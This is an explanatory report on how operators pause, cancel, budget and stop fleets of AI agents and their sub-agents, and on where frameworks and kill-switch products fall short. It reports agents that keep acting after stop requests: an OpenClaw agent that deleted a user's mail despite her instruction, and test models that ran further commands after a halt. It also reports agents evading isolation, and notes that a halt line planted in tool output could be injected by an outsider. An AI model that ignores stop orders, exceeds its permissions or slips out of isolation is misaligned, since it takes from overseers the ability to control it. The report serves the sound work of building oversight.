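# Controlling fleets of AI agents while they run: pausing, redirecting, budgeting and stopping agents and their sub-agents

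## What is a fleet of AI agents, and what can an operator do to it while it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools, until a task is complete. The model alone only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, lets it edit a file, book a meeting or pay a supplier. Many companies now run agents in large numbers, and some agents start other agents and give them parts of the work. An operator's fleet is all the agents the operator is responsible for at one time. The operator may be a single engineer or a whole IT department, and uses a control plane, which is software outside the agents, to see what is running and send commands to it.

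### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as repeated planning, acting and observing. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the history of the task so far. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request such as a search of a mailbox for March invoices. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that the harness has to resend the whole history, called the agent's context, because a model keeps no memory between calls. In the two public collections of coding sessions they studied, sessions averaged 84 steps in one and 87 in the other.

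Some tool calls only read data, while others have an effect, which is a change in the outside world. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) dates an effect from its commit point, the moment after which the tool cannot undo the action by itself. For an email, this is when a mail server accepts it for delivery, and for a payment, it is when a request captures the payment. A stop that arrives before the commit point can prevent the effect. After that, the operator needs a new action, such as a refund, which can fail.

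The model's output usually ends the loop, as it does in 13 of the 17 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) that *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) covers. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for instance, a run continues until the model produces output with no tool call, or until the run reaches a cap on turns if the developer has set one. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than sampling them at random, so the figure describes well-known products and is not an estimate for all frameworks. An operator who wants a run to end sooner needs another way to stop it.

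Operating systems have long been able to suspend and terminate programs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that these controls fit agents badly, because "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An administrator who terminates a payroll program can read its code to see what it would have done next, whereas an agent generates its next steps as it runs. The operating system can limit the agent's memory or end its process, but has no representation of the agent's goal or of what would be lost if the work ended now. Foster's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it explains why some of the controls below, such as replanning, have no counterpart in an ordinary process manager.

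### Sub-agents and the delegation tree

A parent agent can use a tool call to start another agent, called a sub-agent. According to Anthropic, each sub-agent in its coding product Claude Code has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions, but its requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the call that starts a sub-agent immediately returns an identifier. The parent keeps working, and the sub-agent reports its result when it finishes.

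Agents and the sub-agents they start form a delegation tree, and any one agent with everything below it forms a subtree. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a sub-agent cannot start others, each agent can have at most five active children, and at most eight sub-agents can run at once. A user can raise the permitted depth to five levels. Even at two levels, five sub-agents with five children each make thirty agents below the root.

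The following example serves for the rest of the report. A company starts an agent, R, to reconcile the month's supplier invoices. R starts three sub-agents, and two of those start their own:

```
R   reconciles the invoices
├── A   reads supplier mail
├── B   matches invoices to orders
│   ├── B1   first half of the invoices
│   └── B2   second half
└── C   prepares payments
    └── C1   submits them to the bank
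```

The work of all seven agents, from R's first model call to the last call anywhere in the tree, is one run, and the company gives the run a budget of 20 dollars. How far that goes depends on the cost of a model call, which Park and colleagues write as a sum of four terms. With *n* for a number of tokens (the fragments of text in which providers bill) and *p* for the price of one token:

cost = *p*<sub>read</sub> *n*<sub>read</sub> + *p*<sub>write</sub> *n*<sub>write</sub> + *p*<sub>new</sub> *n*<sub>new</sub> + *p*<sub>out</sub> *n*<sub>out</sub>

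The terms cover four kinds of tokens, for which Park and colleagues paid these prices per million with Claude Opus 5.5: $0.22 for stored context that the provider reads again, $5.50 for new context that it stores for later calls, $4.40 for new context that it does not store, and $22 for the model's output. At those prices, a call that rereads 100,000 tokens, stores 2,000 new ones and produces 500 costs about 4.4 cents. Twenty dollars buys about 450 such calls, or about 65 for each of the seven agents.

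### Why operators run many agents at once

Using several agents saves time, because B1 and B2 can each work through half of the invoices while A is still reading mail. Separate contexts also save money, since the operator of an agent that carries the history of every subtask pays for it to reread all of that history at each step. Park and colleagues replayed recorded benchmark runs as though each subtask had received only the history it depended on. This cut input tokens by 8% in the shortest runs and by 33% in the longest. Few calls could run in parallel, however, with an average of 1.3 at any given point in a short task and 2.7 in a long one.

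Many fleets are therefore probably large more because they include many separate runs than because they contain large trees of agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian firms in mid-2026, found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design, except in coding, where products do start worker agents for subtasks. Similarly, only about 15% of the 501 business leaders in a Deloitte survey described their use of several agents as large in scale and coordinated, according to Inc. Russia.

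The largest published count comes from the AI laboratory Anthropic. It had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor screened every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions, too many for people to have judged one by one as they arose. These are Anthropic's own figures. Ordinary companies run far fewer agents. The AI software company Dataiku commissioned a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, and 9% said their organisation ran more than 500 agents, according to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026).

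### The controls

The table gives the intended meaning of each control. Products do not always deliver it.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves intact | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends a run so that it can continue later from the same state. | The context, the plan, finished work and unspent budget. | Nothing directly, but approvals, logins and prices can go out of date during the wait. |
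| Resume | Continues a paused run from its saved state. | Work saved before the pause. | Nothing, provided that the harness does not repeat a step that already had an effect. |
| Cancel | Ends a run for good, after giving it time to close files, release locks and save partial results. | Past effects and whatever the run saved while cleaning up. | The rest of the task. Continuing means starting a new run. |
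| Kill | Ends a run at once, without its cooperation, for example by terminating its process. | Past effects and anything already on disk. | Unsaved work. It can also leave an operation half finished, such as a payment sent but not recorded. |
| Operator message | Adds text from the operator to a running agent's context. The model receives it with a later call. | The run, its history and, unless the message changes it, the plan. | Nothing. It also guarantees nothing, since the model may not act on it. |
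| Replan | Has running agents drop or revise their plan and continue under a new one. | The run and the finished work that still fits. | The old plan and any work that was useful only under it. |
| Budget cap | Sets a limit on money, tokens, time or calls, and refuses further calls once the run reaches it. | Everything the run did below the limit. | The unfinished remainder, unless someone raises the limit. |
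| Attestation | Provides evidence of an agent's identity, configuration or state that the operator can check without trusting the agent. | The whole run. | Nothing. |
| Cascade stop | Applies a stop to an agent and to all its descendants. | The parent, the siblings and their subtrees. | Unfinished work throughout the stopped subtree. |

Operator messages and prompt injections both reach the model as text in its context, but a prompt injection is hostile text that arrives through a source such as a supplier's email.

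Whether a stop works can depend on what carries it out. A cooperative stop takes effect only if the agent or its code acts on a request. An enforced stop comes from something the agent does not control, such as an operating system that ends the agent's process or a bank gateway that refuses its payments. The name of a control, even a commercial "kill switch", rarely shows which kind of stop a product offers.

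Khan spells out the guarantees that operators infer from these words. While a run waits for approval, no effect that needs the approval takes place. A rejected action never happens. A resumed run performs each effect at most once. After the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, the run has no further effects. Vendors imply these guarantees in product names and documentation but do not publish them as a specification.

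*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared seven agent frameworks and protocols and found that their built-in controls vary a good deal. LangGraph, a widely used framework, can cancel runs one at a time or in bulk. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, can cancel only one task at a time, so to cancel them all an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel each one. CrewAI has no way to cancel a run, only limits on time and iterations. Under MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancel request may ignore it. OpenClaw's sub-agent commands can list sub-agents, message them, steer them and kill them along with their children, but not pause them.

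### What "governed" adds

A governed fleet needs more than a stop command. Each agent also needs an owner, an identity, a policy and a budget, and someone has to decide in advance who may stop it.

The owner is a person or team. Reid and colleagues want someone identifiable to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. For the invoice run, this might be the head of accounts payable, who can judge whether a halted payment matters more than a wrong one. Identity lets the operator connect an action to the agent that took it, which is difficult when agents share credentials. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent can fall back on the main agent's login details, and according to the spring 2026 documentation, full separation was not yet available. If C1 paid a supplier with R's credentials, the bank's log might show only R.

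A policy fixes which tools and effects an agent may use. It has to cover delegation too, or an agent could escape its limits by starting a child with wider ones. The runtime that Zhan and colleagues built applies this rule:

scope(child) ⊆ grant(child) ∩ scope(parent)

A child agent can hold only permissions that the administrator grants it and its parent also holds. C1 can therefore submit payments only if the administrator allows it and C holds the same permission. This rule prevents permissions from growing on the way down the tree, but it also means that R, at the top, must hold every permission that any agent below it will need. To limit R's permissions, an operator has to start some agents separately instead of letting R create them.

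Setting agents' budgets and deciding who can stop them are management decisions as much as technical ones. According to Inc. Russia, Cisco gives each manager a token budget, and managers may switch off an agent that brings no return. Kurt Muehmel, Dataiku's head of AI strategy, recommends keeping a single inventory of every agent, whoever built it, with a named owner for each and a prior decision about who can stop it. Few firms seem close to this. Only 10% of the officers in Dataiku's survey believed that their organisation could reliably find and contain a problem agent within one to two hours. Dataiku sells software for managing AI, and the answers are self-assessments, not drill results. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a separate VentureBeat survey, which found that 21% of enterprises could not stop runaway agent spending in real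 time and that the median enterprise used three orchestration platforms at once. With three platforms, a stop command on one may well not reach agents on the other two.

### What "stop C" can mean

Suppose the operator of the invoice run notices a wrong account number in C's payment list and orders C to stop. Interpreted most narrowly, the order ends only C's own loop, and C1, a separate agent, can keep submitting payments from the list it already has. A cascade stop would end C1 as well, but it could not recall a payment that C1 submitted a minute earlier, because that payment is past its commit point. It would also miss B2, which is not below C in the tree, even if B2 had read C's list and begun to mark those invoices as settled in the company's accounts. Zhan and colleagues distinguish authority, which runs from parent to child, from influence, which follows whatever an agent has read.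 The two can diverge widely, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared package repository. An operator who says "stop C" could mean the agent, its subtree, its pending payments or everything that now depends on its output, and each requires a different command.

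## Will an agent stop when told to, or must it be stopped from outside?

A cooperative stop depends on how the agent responds to a request, while an enforced stop does not. The two can look the same to the person giving the order, as they did in a widely reported case from February 2026.

### The OpenClaw mail case

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used the agent OpenClaw for weeks to sort a small test inbox. She then pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. It began deleting mail anyway. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which one of its commands carries the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue twice ordered the agent to stop, in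 different words, then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue says that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the resulting summary dropped her instruction. In compaction, the harness replaces older history with a shorter summary to make room in the context. Losing the instruction would explain why the agent began deleting emails, but not why it continued after she objected, because her objections were new messages. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This contradicts her explanation, but her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have written that reply whether or not the instruction had survived compaction.

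The stops more likely failed because of how OpenClaw handles chat messages. Its software aborts the run when a message consists solely of a phrase on its stop list, whatever the model would have done. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) points out that Yue wrote "do not do that" and some variations on "stop", but never "stop" alone, so her messages probably went to the model as ordinary text.

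Within about two days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that treats the exact phrase "do not do that" as a stop order, along with "please stop", "stop openclaw" and equivalents in other languages. The timing and wording suggest, but do not prove, that this was a response to her case. The current OpenClaw help page lists 20 English stop phrases, which do not include "Stop, those are my personal emails". A stop phrase works only if the user sends it as a message on its own.

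The case rests on Yue's posts, and PC Gamer acknowledges that it may not have happened as she described. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry reports only that the agent "attempted to delete" her mail. We can't tell from one anecdote how often agents ignore a stop request. It does show that a user can send both kinds of stop from the same chat window, and may not know, when in a hurry, which one a sentence will trigger.

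### How often models stop on request

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. The paper proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server can send to an AI agent. Its four forms ask the agent to withdraw before it starts (*deny*), slow down (*throttle*), take note and proceed (*warn*), or stop in the middle of a task (*halt*). Under the proposed rules, an unfinished task is not a valid reason to continue after a halt.

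To test the halt, Munirathinam had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do a routine server check. Each agent connected over SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote machine, and had to report disk use, memory, load and the busiest processes, then write a summary. This usually took four commands. The harness delivered the halt after the first or second command. In half of the halt trials, it appended the text to the output of the agent's latest command, and in the other half it inserted the same text into the conversation as a message.

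| Where the halt appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs that mentioned the halt | Further commands per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |
| In the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | about 2.5 |

The agents also completed the task in 20 control runs with no halt. Placement therefore greatly affected whether the final answer mentioned the halt, but did not affect whether the agent stopped. The typical agent in the second group ran its remaining commands, wrote the summary and only then noted that someone had requested a halt. Other research has also found that some models circumvent a shutdown to finish a task.

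Munirathinam concedes that some of these agents may have been finishing a short job rather than ignoring the order. That would do little harm if only a couple of read-only commands were left. In the invoice run, however, two or three more commands from C1 could mean two or three more payments.

The result does not hold for every model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 94%). GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none (95% confidence interval 0% to 17%). Gemini completed all ten of its control runs, so it was responding to the halt rather than finishing early.

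A *deny* at login, before any work had begun, was more effective overall. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11, or 82.5% across the four. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, registered the notice in only three trials and withdrew in none. Munirathinam concludes that requests work better at login than in the middle of a task, but this doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4o-mini's withdrawal rate fell from 100% at login to zero during the task, while Gemini's rose from 55% to 80%. Operators therefore can't tell whether a model will abandon a job by testing whether it will decline to start one.

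The milder forms of the signal had little effect. Agents that received *throttle* ran about as many commands as agents that received nothing, and in 100 trials no agent passed a *warn* on to its user. A competing instruction could also override a *deny*. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials, but it went ahead in four of five when its instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check.

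Munirathinam then tried an enforced stop. The harness scanned every tool result for the halt line and, if it found the line, ended the loop before the next model call. In a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs, with no tool calls after the halt. When the same models received only the request, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, but each of the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent of the six, stopped in at most five of 20. The runs that continued made 195 further tool calls, or about two each.

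The 120 out of 120 result is not evidence about the models, because the code ended the loop whatever they produced. Munirathinam calls it an engineering check. It shows that the interceptor could handle six models' ways of calling tools. The interceptor also raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt, but those runs contained only harmless tool output. Because it reacts to a pattern in tool output, a supplier who put the halt line in an email could presumably stop agent A. A safer design would accept stop orders only from a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

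This single-author preprint used small samples, short tasks and, for the SSH tests, one server. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to later models. The variation in compliance between models is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both the SSH and the simulated tests. An operator who relies on asking agents to stop has to measure compliance again for every new model, but compliance matters much less if the stop is enforced.

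### Where a stop can be enforced

An enforced stop needs a point that the agent's work has to pass through. An ordinary company system has six main candidates. The times in this table follow from how each mechanism works and are not measurements.

| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What it misses | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop boundary: the harness checks for a stop order between steps. | The next model call and the next tool call. | A call in progress, and programs the agent has started in the background. | The rest of the current step, which may be seconds or, with a slow tool, hours. |
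| Model gateway: a proxy carries requests from agents to models. | New model calls, and with them new decisions. | Tool calls that the model has already requested, and any model the agent reaches by another route. | Until the next model call. |
| Tool gateway: a proxy carries calls from agents to tools. | New tool calls that use the gateway. | Tools the agent reaches directly, such as shell commands. Model calls continue and cost money. | Until the next tool call. |
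| Host process: the operating system ends the agent's process. | The loop and everything else in that process. | Separate processes, jobs on other machines, and any supervisor program that restarts the agent. | Almost no time, once the operator has access to the machine. |
| Credentials: an administrator revokes the agent's keys or logins. | Actions that need those credentials, from any machine. | Work that needs no login or uses a different one. | No wait if the service checks for revocation at every request. Otherwise, until the credential expires. |
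| Network: a firewall isolates the agent's machine. | New traffic to and from the machine. | Changes to local files, and models that run on the machine itself. | Until the rule takes effect. Connections that are already open may last longer. |

The six mechanisms differ in how much can still happen after the order to stop. Suppose C1's model has just returned a batch of ten payment calls. A block at the model gateway prevents an eleventh, but the harness can still execute all ten. A block at the tool gateway stops any of the ten that have not yet gone through, but C1 may keep retrying and use up the run's 20 dollars. Killing C1's process also ends the retries, unless C1 has handed the list of payments to a separate script. When the effect is dangerous, it therefore makes sense to block the tool first, then kill the process, and then revoke the credentials in case something is still running.

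Revocation has the widest reach, since it works even when nobody knows which machine an agent is on, but it can be slow. If C1 submits a payment every 20 seconds with a ten-minute token, and the bank checks only the token's expiry time, C1 could submit up to 30 payments after the operator revokes the token. If C1 shares R's credentials, revoking them also cuts off R and every other agent that uses them.

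Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, deals with the delay by giving every permission a limited life. A child's permission cannot outlast its parent's:

τ<sub>child</sub> ≤ τ<sub>parent</sub>

Here τ is how long a permission remains valid. A long run needs a controller that renews permissions at intervals, and an operator can stop the run's actions by ending the renewals. The actions then stop within one interval, so shorter intervals allow a faster stop but require more renewals.

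Withdrawing a permission early is more complicated under Tallam's definitions. Each step in a delegation chain records the permissions an agent held when it delegated, and losing a permission later does not change that record. If at 10:05 an administrator takes away R's permission to pay, C1 keeps the permission it received through R at 10:00. C1 loses it only when the time limit passes or the control system explicitly narrows C1's own rights.

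### The "stop-anywhere" design

Tallam's paper proposes a control system that could intervene at any step of an agent's work. Of the five planes in the paper's title, the reasoning plane decides whether an action may proceed, and the network, identity, endpoint (the machine on which the agent runs) and data planes carry out the decision. If the reasoning plane blocks C1's payment, for example, the identity plane can withhold the permission while the network plane refuses the connection to the bank. The aim is to make one decision using information about the whole delegation chain, instead of relying on four systems that each have information about only part of it.

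The reasoning plane makes its decisions at seven mediation points. In the invoice run these would be:

1. **Plan formation.** C settles on a plan to pay 40 invoices.
2. **Context retrieval.** C looks up the suppliers' account details.
3. **Tool selection.** C1 chooses the bank's payment tool.
4. **Argument generation.** C1 fills in an amount and an account number.
5. **Action commit.** The payment request leaves the company's systems.
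6. **Output return.** The bank's reply comes back to C1.
7. **Audit emission.** The system seals its record of the payment.

At each point the system can choose among six basic interventions, called interruption primitives. *Pause* suspends the agent until a condition holds or a time limit passes. *Escalate* sends the decision to a person or to an agent with more authority. *Narrow* lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, and *modify* rewrites the proposed action, for instance by correcting the account number. *Defer* holds an action until a specified check finishes, and sets a deadline for it. *Rollback* returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and tries to reverse its effects since then.

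These options matter because a plain refusal often blocks more than it needs to. If C's list contains one wrong account number, *modify* could correct that payment while the other 39 continue. Rollback is much harder to provide because the system needs a saved state from before the action and a way to reverse every effect. Some effects, such as a sent email, can't be reversed. Tallam proposes that the operator classify actions in advance and require explicit permission for the irreversible ones.

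None of the six terminates the agent. In this scheme, a denial pauses the agent indefinitely but leaves its process and saved state in place, so an operator who wants the agent gone still has to terminate the process.

Tallam argues that the design leaves no step at which a violation could go undetected. That holds only if the software exposes all seven points. Tallam acknowledges that most current agent software gives the least access to the first, plan formation, where a stop would come earliest. A simple loop may have no explicit plan to inspect, and the model usually returns the tool's name and arguments together, so the third and fourth points become one. Existing products mostly intervene at the fifth point, just before the action takes effect.

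Tallam has tested only the core of the decision engine, not the full system with live agents. The core reached decisions in a few millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. The full system's speed would depend mainly on how quickly the four enforcement planes carry out a decision.

### What commercial kill switches do

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents. The products from CrowdStrike, MuleSoft and JetStream Security act at different enforcement points listed in the table.

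The security company CrowdStrike launched its version on November 3, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. According to CrowdStrike's announcement, an administrator can terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. But the product stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point through which a company routes its AI traffic, so at launch the product could block that traffic but could not yet stop the agent on the machine where it runs.

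That difference matters by CrowdStrike's own reasoning. In a second release, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that network-only tools cannot stop an action that takes place on the endpoint, or detect an agent's use of a model on its own machine. It adds that hooks inside the agent, which inspect its prompts, miss the model's responses and some of the agent's actions. This is a sales argument for a product that combines all three approaches, but the technical points are sound and also apply to a gateway stop. The first release says that the block on restarting covers a chosen machine or group of machines, while the second says that it covers the whole organisation. A customer would need to know which is true, because a block on one machine does not stop an agent that can restart on another.

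MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, enforces stops at the model gateway. MuleSoft says in its product post that an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or all of a customer's agents. Once the operator quarantines an agent, every MuleSoft model proxy refuses its traffic and neighbouring agents refuse its requests. Quarantine should leave healthy agents on the same host running, whereas shutting down the host would stop them too. But it can block only traffic that passes through MuleSoft's proxies, and MuleSoft does not claim in the post that it ends the agent's process.

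MuleSoft also says that a "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact earlier state, so a mistaken stop delays the work by only a few seconds. That may be true of the agent itself, but C1, like any paused agent, might resume with an expired bank login or a list of invoices that someone has since paid by hand.

JetStream's product stops an AI agent by revoking its access rights, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, which reports the company's announcement. The company says the product maps each agent's rights and responsible owner, can revoke one agent's rights without affecting others, logs who did so, and can reverse the action. Stopping one agent alone requires each agent to have its own rights, so if agents share a login, the product would have to separate them first or stop them together. The agent could also keep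 acting until outside services honour the revocation, and the announcement does not specify how long that would take.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, Trust3 AI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, whereas CrowdStrike's waits for an administrator. That wait adds time that a technical measure of stopping speed would not include. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the difficult part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

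CrowdStrike's launch announcement, MuleSoft's post and the report on JetStream contain no measured stopping times, failure rates or results from an outside tester, so they are best read as descriptions of what the products are designed to do. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent outside production before they need to. A useful drill would also count the tool calls that succeed after the stop order, as Munirathinam did, and would include the difficult cases: a slow tool call already in progress, a background script, a model on the agent's own machine and a login that several agents share.

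## Does a paused or cancelled run stop acting on the world?

An agent framework can accept a stop order, report that the run has stopped, and still let the run send an email or a payment. Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, measures this failure in six open-source frameworks. Many of the tests replace the model with a scripted plan, so they examine the software around the model rather than whether the model follows an instruction to stop.

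Khan tests the four guarantees introduced earlier: effects wait for any approval they need, rejected effects never happen, resuming a run repeats no effect, and no effect occurs after a reported stop. None of the six frameworks kept all four. Khan is the paper's only author and built the repair it recommends, which is a reason for caution, but the makers of two of the frameworks document some of the same behaviour.

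### Effects that land during a pause

A model can return several tool calls in one turn, and many frameworks run them in parallel. Suppose C1's model returns two calls together. One pays an invoice and needs the operator's approval, and the other emails the supplier to announce the payment.

1. The harness starts both calls, each on its own branch.
2. The payment branch reaches the approval gate and suspends.
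3. The email branch has no gate, so it continues and the email leaves.
4. The operator sees a paused run and reads the payment request.
5. The operator rejects the payment because the account number is wrong. The supplier already has the email.

Khan calls this a sibling leak. It breaks the second guarantee as well as the first, since a rejection can't prevent something that has already happened. Answering faster doesn't help. LangGraph, for example, starts all the steps that are ready in a round and returns control only when the round is over, so the email has gone before the operator can see the request. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each setting, and the parallel action took effect every time.

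Khan ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph to find where the leak begins and ends. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval gate and one to three effects.

| Position of the effect | Landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

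The pause therefore stops the workflow, but only at the end of the current round. A developer can allow for this by placing any effect that depends on the operator's decision after the gate, on the same branch. In the example, C1 should send the email only after the payment step has finished.

Whether the leak is a defect depends on what "pause" means. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, says in its documentation that an interrupt, its term for such a gate, will "pause graph execution" until someone responds. A developer could easily take this to mean that the whole workflow stops. Keshav28291, who posted *Getting Multiple Interrupts at the same time from graph* on LangChain's forum, expected that and was surprised when two approval requests arrived at once. The reply was that this is "likely how it should be". LangChain also explains how to answer several parallel interrupts together, so it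 plainly expects other branches to keep running while one is paused.

Khan agrees that parallel branches should not normally block one another. The complaint is only that someone who requires approval before a refund expects no refund until approval is given. In the random workflows, effects behind their own gate did wait, so the danger lies in effects that the operator thought the pause covered but the developer had not put behind the gate.

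### Effects that happen twice

The third guarantee fails when a framework resumes by repeating work. Suppose one step in C1's workflow pays a supplier's deposit and then asks the operator to approve the balance. LangGraph saves the state of the workflow and waits. When the operator approves, LangGraph reruns the whole step from the top instead of continuing from the line where it stopped, so C1 pays the deposit a second time. The approval request now returns the operator's answer instead of pausing, and C1 pays the balance too.

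LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to make any effect before an interrupt idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, while sending money usually isn't. LangChain also advises putting effects after the interrupt or in a separate step. This works, but the operator's guarantee then depends on how a developer arranged the code.

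When a LangGraph step resumes after a pause, the code before its interrupt() call runs again. This caused a problem for Anthony, whose team had work that was supposed to run exactly once before a person checked it. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, he asked LangChain's forum whether a step could detect that it was resuming. A user whose role isn't stated replied that there was no supported way. LangGraph sets an internal flag on resume, but it sets the same flag when it retries a step after an error. The user called the repetition "the contract" and recommended splitting the step in two.

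Splitting the step leaves one gap. LangChain warns that if a step fails after its effect but before it completes, a retry can repeat the effect. Khan found a related problem in LangGraph's "sync" mode, the most durable of three. According to LangChain's documentation, this mode saves every change before the next step begins. Khan reported that a crash during the save could make a finished step run again on one machine and not on another, because nothing fixed the order in which two records reached the disk. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and maintainers and community members have proposed three fixes.

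LangChain also advises developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies before the agent next acts on the world, because these can change during a long pause.

### Effects that land after the run has ended

Now suppose that C1 calls the bank through an ordinary blocking function, which occupies its thread until the bank answers. The operator cancels the run. The harness stops waiting for the function and reports the run as cancelled, but it has no way to interrupt the thread. Three seconds later the bank accepts the payment. Khan calls this a cancellation orphan. (Whether cancelling C would reach C1 at all is a separate problem.)

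A timeout can produce the same result without an operator. If the harness limits the bank call to 30 seconds, it can report a failure at that point while the thread keeps running. This may be worse than an ordinary orphan, because R might respond to the reported failure by starting a second payment while the first is still going through.

Here is how the six frameworks did in Khan's tests:

| Framework | Parallel effect lands during approval | Effect repeats on resume | Blocking call outlives cancel | Asynchronous call outlives cancel | Effect lands after a reported timeout |
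|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | No, but the report comes late |

The cells marked "no" show that frameworks can avoid most of these problems. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI store completed work with the paused run, so a resumed run reads the old result instead of repeating the effect. Asynchronous calls in Python stop cleanly because the runtime can interrupt them while they wait for an answer. The equivalent call in JavaScript can't be interrupted, so the same LangGraph design passes this test in Python and fails it in JavaScript. An operator can't tell from the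 cancel button which kind of call it will try to stop.

OpenAI's kit treats a timeout on a blocking tool as risky and rejects the configuration before the agent starts. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the late call has finished and taken effect. This avoids a false report but is less useful, because the caller waits past the deadline and the payment happens anyway. CrewAI also asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate for a call to bypass. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for whole runs, so Khan imposed one from outside, which partly explains those two failures.

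LlamaIndex resumed cleanly in Khan's test, but the test covered only a completed step. LlamaIndex says in *durable workflows* that completed steps do not run again, while a step in progress when the workflow saved its state restarts from the beginning. If C1 had paid the deposit and was still inside that step, a restored run could pay it twice. The timeout result may not hold in every case either, since a user has reported a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

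### How often the leak would occur

A sibling leak can happen only when a model requests a consequential action and something else in the same turn. Khan measured how often models do this on ten invented tasks, with 100 runs per task. Each task offered one consequential tool, such as a transfer, and two read-only tools. In a second experiment, Khan connected live models to a real LangGraph workflow and recorded whether the consequential action took effect during the approval pause. Khan chose three of the ten tasks for this experiment because they tended to produce the leak.

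| Model | Combined the calls, all ten tasks | Combined the calls, worst task | Live runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0 of 300 |

Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 (18%) leaked, including every run in which a model combined the calls. Khan repeated the live experiment with GPT-4o on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js, where 121 and 143 of 300 runs leaked, respectively, so the effect is not limited to one scheduler.

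The 18% figure from the live runs is an estimate of how often these models cause a leak in a workflow with the approval gate in the wrong place. It does not measure how many companies have built such a workflow. Khan's workflow put the gate on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so a leak was almost certain once a model combined the calls. Khan acknowledges this and treats the model's behaviour as the real unknown. The random workflows suggest that if the gate had been on the consequential action itself, that action would have waited and only a harmless read would have gone ahead.

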